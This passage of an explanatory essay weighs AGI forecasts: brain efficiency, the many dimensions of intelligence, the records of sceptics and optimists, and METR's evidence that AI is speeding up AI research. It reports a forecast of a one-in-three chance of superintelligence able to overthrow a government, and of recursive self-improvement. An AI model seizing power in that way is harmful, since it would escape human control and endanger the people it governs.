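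The first emulations would also cost far more than the human expert, at perhaps $40,000 an hour to run compared with about $200. These estimates are rough, but the conclusion would hold even if the cost of emulation were off by a factor of ten. According to the assessment, emulation would have a role mainly if governments stopped the development of more advanced AI long enough for emulation to catch up.

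### What brains still do better

Brains learn from far less data than language models do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of thirteen. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion words and parts of words, more than 100,000 times as much. Brains also use less energy. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, while training GPT-3 took an estimated 1,287 megawatt-hours, about 370 times as much.

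Comparing how much data and energy a child and an AI model need to learn makes the brain look slightly more efficient than it is. A child has eyes and hands to learn with and a head start from evolution, and a model learns a wider range of material, such as tax law in forty languages. A company also pays for the energy to train a model only once, however many people then use it.

Still, the enormous gap in data between AI systems and brains shows that today's training methods are nowhere near the best possible. That doesn't mean AGI is far away, because a developer can buy much more text and electricity than any brain will ever get. Inefficient learning becomes a real obstacle where the data doesn't exist, as with the results of experiments that nobody has run.

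The gap could even be a reason to expect AGI sooner. The simple calculation behind the lifetime anchor implies that a machine that learned as efficiently as a child would need about 10^24 operations to reach adult-level ability, only ten times what GPT-3's training used in 2020. If Byrnes is right and someone finds the brain's learning algorithm, computers able to run it will already have existed for years.

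## What do the objections imply about when human-level AI will arrive?

The difficulty of emulating a brain delays AGI only if every other route fails, so it is of little use for forecasting. The many dimensions of intelligence matter more. If AGI has to match people at everything, it will arrive only when AI has acquired the last of these abilities, and sceptics need to show that this will be late.

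### How much delay do extra dimensions cause?

Suppose that AGI requires ten abilities, and that each has a 50 per cent chance of reaching human level by 2035 and a 90 per cent chance by 2041. (These dates are invented.) As in the earlier example, the chance of AGI by 2041 is 90 per cent if the abilities rise together but only 35 per cent if they are independent. The table shows the resulting dates for AGI, assuming that the uncertainty about each ability follows a bell curve.

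| What AGI requires | Even chance of AGI by about |
|---|---|
| Ten abilities that rise together | 2035 |
| Ten abilities whose dates correlate at 0.7 | 2039 |
| Any nine of ten independent abilities | 2040 |
| All ten independent abilities | 2042 |
| A hundred independent abilities | 2047 |
| Nine of these abilities, plus one with an even chance by 2060 | 2060 |

Going from ten abilities to a hundred delays human-level AI by only about five years, whereas one especially hard ability among the ten delays it by 25 years compared with all ten improving together. Finding one such ability therefore supports a distant date much more than lengthening the list does. The best candidate so far is learning on the job over many months.

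AI can reach human level in some abilities years before others. On the four-ability extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index, models were ahead of every human group in science by 2023, but in August 2026 they were only level with skilled generalists at long computer tasks.

### Definitions that don't require everything

OpenAI's charter only requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Suppose that every job uses four of the ten abilities, and that all combinations are equally common. A machine that lacked one ability could do 60 per cent of jobs, but one that lacked two could do only 33 per cent. So AI could meet this definition while one ability lagged behind, but not two, at least if jobs are this simple.

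The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used a similar rule in 2022, when he offered Elon Musk a bet that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2029. Marcus listed five tasks, including following the plot of a film and working as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and said he would lose if AI managed any three. If AI had an independent 70 per cent chance of managing each task, it would have a 17 per cent chance of managing all five and an 84 per cent chance of managing at least three.

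Some forecasters care most about whether AI can do AI research, which requires far fewer abilities than human-level AI does. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when there will be an "automated coder", a system so capable that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Such a system wouldn't have to be able to cook or comfort a patient. But if it made research much faster, the other abilities might arrive sooner, and their arrival dates would no longer be independent.

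### The sceptics' record

Kelly wrote on The Technium in 2017 that there was "zero evidence" that AI was improving exponentially, by which he meant doubling in power at regular intervals. He said that only the inputs, such as computing power, were growing that way. Kurzweil told Kelly that he expected this, because each new level of ability takes exponentially more effort than the last, and that his forecast of 2029 still looked comfortable.

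Newsroom America reports that METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has been doubling every four months. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen more linearly, but Epoch AI notes that when the index launched, a five-point gain roughly corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. Kelly was therefore wrong to expect that no measure of AI's output would grow exponentially, though Kurzweil's picture of steady gains from exponentially growing effort fits the index quite well.

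Some of the earlier growth in the time horizon was less impressive than it looked. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between two and thirty minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

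The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take, the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at one doubling every four months, that would shift a forecast by only about five months.

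A bigger worry is that test tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google, using a stricter standard of 80 per cent success. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's.

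Kokotajlo thinks an 80 per cent horizon of about one working year, or 2,000 hours, would be enough for an automated coder. If the horizon starts at 26.7 hours and doubles every four months, it would reach that length in late 2028. Starting from 12 minutes would delay this until early 2031. Naam also argues that the horizon on real work is growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend. If it started at 12 minutes and doubled every eight months, it would reach 2,000 hours in 2035.

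If the trend is right, a 133-fold gap would take a little over two years to close, and the doubling time matters at least as much as the starting point. The 80 per cent standard may also be too harsh for real work, an objection that Naam discusses. If a quarter of the tasks that researchers hand over were impossible, even a perfect model would fall short of 80 per cent.

Other sceptical predictions are harder to score. Allen and Greaves expected people still to be wondering at the end of this century whether the singularity was near, and we can't check that yet. But they also complained in 2011 that an excellent chess program couldn't use its skill to play other games. Six years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with a single method, and language models have since become far more general than that. In 2014 the roboticist Alan Winfield compared the gap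 between computers of the time and human-level AI to the gap between ordinary space flight and travelling faster than light. His comparison suggests a very long time but gives no date, so nothing short of AGI could prove it wrong.

In 1979 Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue showed that he was wrong, which supports Kelly's view that intelligence has many dimensions. But in 2023, after seeing what language models could do, Hofstadter said that his core beliefs about AI were collapsing and that machines might soon eclipse humanity.

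In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) is impatient with sceptics who play what he calls a "shell game", asking to be woken when AI does some remarkable thing, then choosing a new thing once it has. He says that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have named AI solving major mathematical problems as a time to panic, and it has now happened. Kelly noticed the same habit in 2017, writing that we keep redefining AI and making it harder, which "imprisons it in the future".

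### The optimists' record

Optimists have been getting dates wrong for longer. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, and it took nearly forty. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Moravec's projection of human-level AI by about 2010 and Markram's promise of a model human brain within ten years also failed.

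In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published a study of 95 predictions, over a third of which put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were no better than anyone else's. A forecaster who always predicts twenty years is probably relying on a feeling about the future rather than a calculation.

The optimists Simon and Newell were right that machines would master chess, but they expected it far too early. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a different mistake in 2016 when he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years. Software did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals are still hiring radiologists, whose work involves much more than looking at images.

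Recent predictions have similar problems. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. With a month left, this looks very unlikely, because AI agents still fail too often to replace all of a company's programmers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

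In the best-documented optimistic forecast, *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how superhuman AI might arrive by the end of 2027. That was their most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent. The predicted pace was therefore about 33 to 54 per cent too fast, which is a real error but far smaller than Simon's.

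This record gives sceptics good reason to distrust confident forecasts that AGI is near, but not to expect it in any particular decade. Today's forecasters also have machines that can hold a conversation and write programs, which Simon did not, and they can at least measure how quickly those machines are improving.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Their most important new evidence comes from inside Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

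The published estimate is based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

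In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. But METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the basis for these conclusions.

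Even forecasters who expected AI to speed up research were surprised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds still better AI.) Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration is clear only when the company's unreleased models are included.

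Ajeya Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she works out what a doubling would require.

1. Models improve through better software and through more computation. If software alone is responsible for the doubling, software progress has to be two to three times as fast as before.
2. Software progress needs both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Suppose that both matter equally, so that progress is proportional to the square root of their product. With the same computing power, going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work.
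3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Allowing for this, the work has to speed up about tenfold.

This is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. Cotra compares it to a researcher living ten days for every day that passes outside. If the effect compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence less than a year away.

The same formula also supports the sceptics' case. Because of the square root, a hundredfold increase in researchers' work makes software progress only ten times as fast, even before ideas get harder to find. Experiments would increasingly limit how fast software improves.

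### Kelly on "thinkism"

Kelly made a version of this argument in 2017, using the name "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody can cure ageing by reading every existing paper and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain the answer. Finding it takes more experiments, and cells grow at their own speed. Physicists a thousand times smarter than ours would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Kelly applies this to AI too, saying that inventing new kinds of mind takes data and trial and error as well as intelligence.

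The time that experiments take is a good argument against instant progress, but a weaker one against fast progress in AI research, where the experiments run on computers. A researcher can test many ideas on small models in a day, without the delays of biology experiments, which have to wait for cells to divide. But large training runs still take weeks or months, and companies have a limited number of chips.

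The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks that AI research is unusually well suited to today's models. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he compares it to mathematics. AI struggled with school math competitions in 2024, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in the subject. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful mathematical questions or find new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand things, whereas an AI company mostly wants a recipe for training better models and can check whether a new recipe works.

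Checking is not always so easy. Models failed to design useful tests for METR, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone also has to choose which experiments are worth running, and the results may take months to come in. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company now has an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks and aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. It also warns that research has many potential bottlenecks and that people still set the priorities.

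The invented example can illustrate the disagreement. Its ten independent abilities had an even chance of all being ready by about the middle of 2042, fifteen and a half years from the start of 2027. If research on all of them goes twice as fast, that date moves to late 2034. If only half of the work speeds up, and the other half is things like collecting data from robots or watching how a manager's decisions turn out, the date moves only to 2038. Even if thinking were infinitely fast in the half that speeds up, the date would be no earlier than late 2034.

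Skill at AI research could therefore be the one dimension of intelligence that improves the others, as optimists hope, but how much it improves them depends on what limits each one. Better algorithms might let a model remember what it learned last month, but they can't supply ten years of results from a drug trial that hasn't started.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

METR's finding immediately changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had previously given this only a 50 per cent chance of happening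 before 2029. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects progress to be almost as fast. According to Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year, if nothing slows development.

The founders of Google DeepMind also expect AGI soon. Digg reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg gave a provisional 65 per cent chance that "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks most people can, would arrive before 2028. Demis Hassabis uses a much stricter definition, which Kahn quotes as "all the cognitive capabilities humans can", including those of the greatest scientists and artists. In January he said current systems were "nowhere near" this and that it was five to ten years away. By October, according to The Free Press Journal, he was saying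 two to three years.

Hassabis said in January that AI still lacked several abilities, such as learning continuously, learning from a few examples and remembering things long-term, and that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs. In the autumn, AI still lacked at least the ability to learn continuously. He seems to have become more confident that researchers will close these gaps quickly.

Patel's change of mind was just as large. Earlier in 2026 Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away, but now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still agrees with sceptics that models lack an important ability, arguing that they learn poorly and are less productive in ordinary jobs as a result. But Patel now thinks models may be good enough to automate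 AI research without learning well, and that this research will then improve their ability to learn.

In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that better software alone will set off runaway progress within three years, while computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

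Surveys and forecasting sites cover more people but go out of date quickly. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. On the forecasting site Metaculus, users in early 2025 gave even odds of AGI by the early 2030s. Their definition requires AI to assemble a complicated model car, so slow progress in robotics would delay AGI by that definition even if AI could do every office job. The surveys and the Metaculus forecast all predate METR's finding.

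| Forecaster | What they are forecasting | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that replaces the best AI researchers | 2027 |
| Legg | AI that does what most people can do mentally | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI with every human cognitive ability | 2028 to 2029 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Marcus | At least three of five varied tasks | Not by the end of 2029 |
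| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| AI researchers in 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | Even chance by 2047 |
| LeCun | Human-level AI from language models | Never |

### Which long forecasts rest on the two objections?

None of these people thinks the difficulty of emulating brains will make the wait for human-level AI long. Cotra's biological anchors forecast used the brain only to estimate computing power. The emulation argument has almost disappeared from AGI forecasts, which makes sense now that engineers have made this much progress without a theory of the brain.

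The argument from many dimensions has survived, usually as a claim that AI lacks one particular ability. For LeCun, that ability is a "world model", which would let a machine predict the consequences of its actions. He said at Davos that language models have done well because "language is easy", and that we still don't have domestic robots because the physical world is much harder. Marcus's five tasks test whether AI is reliable across very different situations. Both men could be right about what is missing but wrong about how long it will take to develop, since LeCun himself has founded a company to build world models.

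Erdil's forecast rests mostly on arguments other than these objections. He doubts that software can keep improving very fast without more chips and real-world data, and that doubt would apply even if intelligence had only one dimension. Economic forecasts also have to allow for slow adoption. Ravi Kumar, who runs the technology company Cognizant, said at Davos that most businesses hadn't yet done the hard work of reorganising themselves to use the AI they already had.

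Some of these disagreements will be settled soon. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that by the end of that year, AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the online shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.
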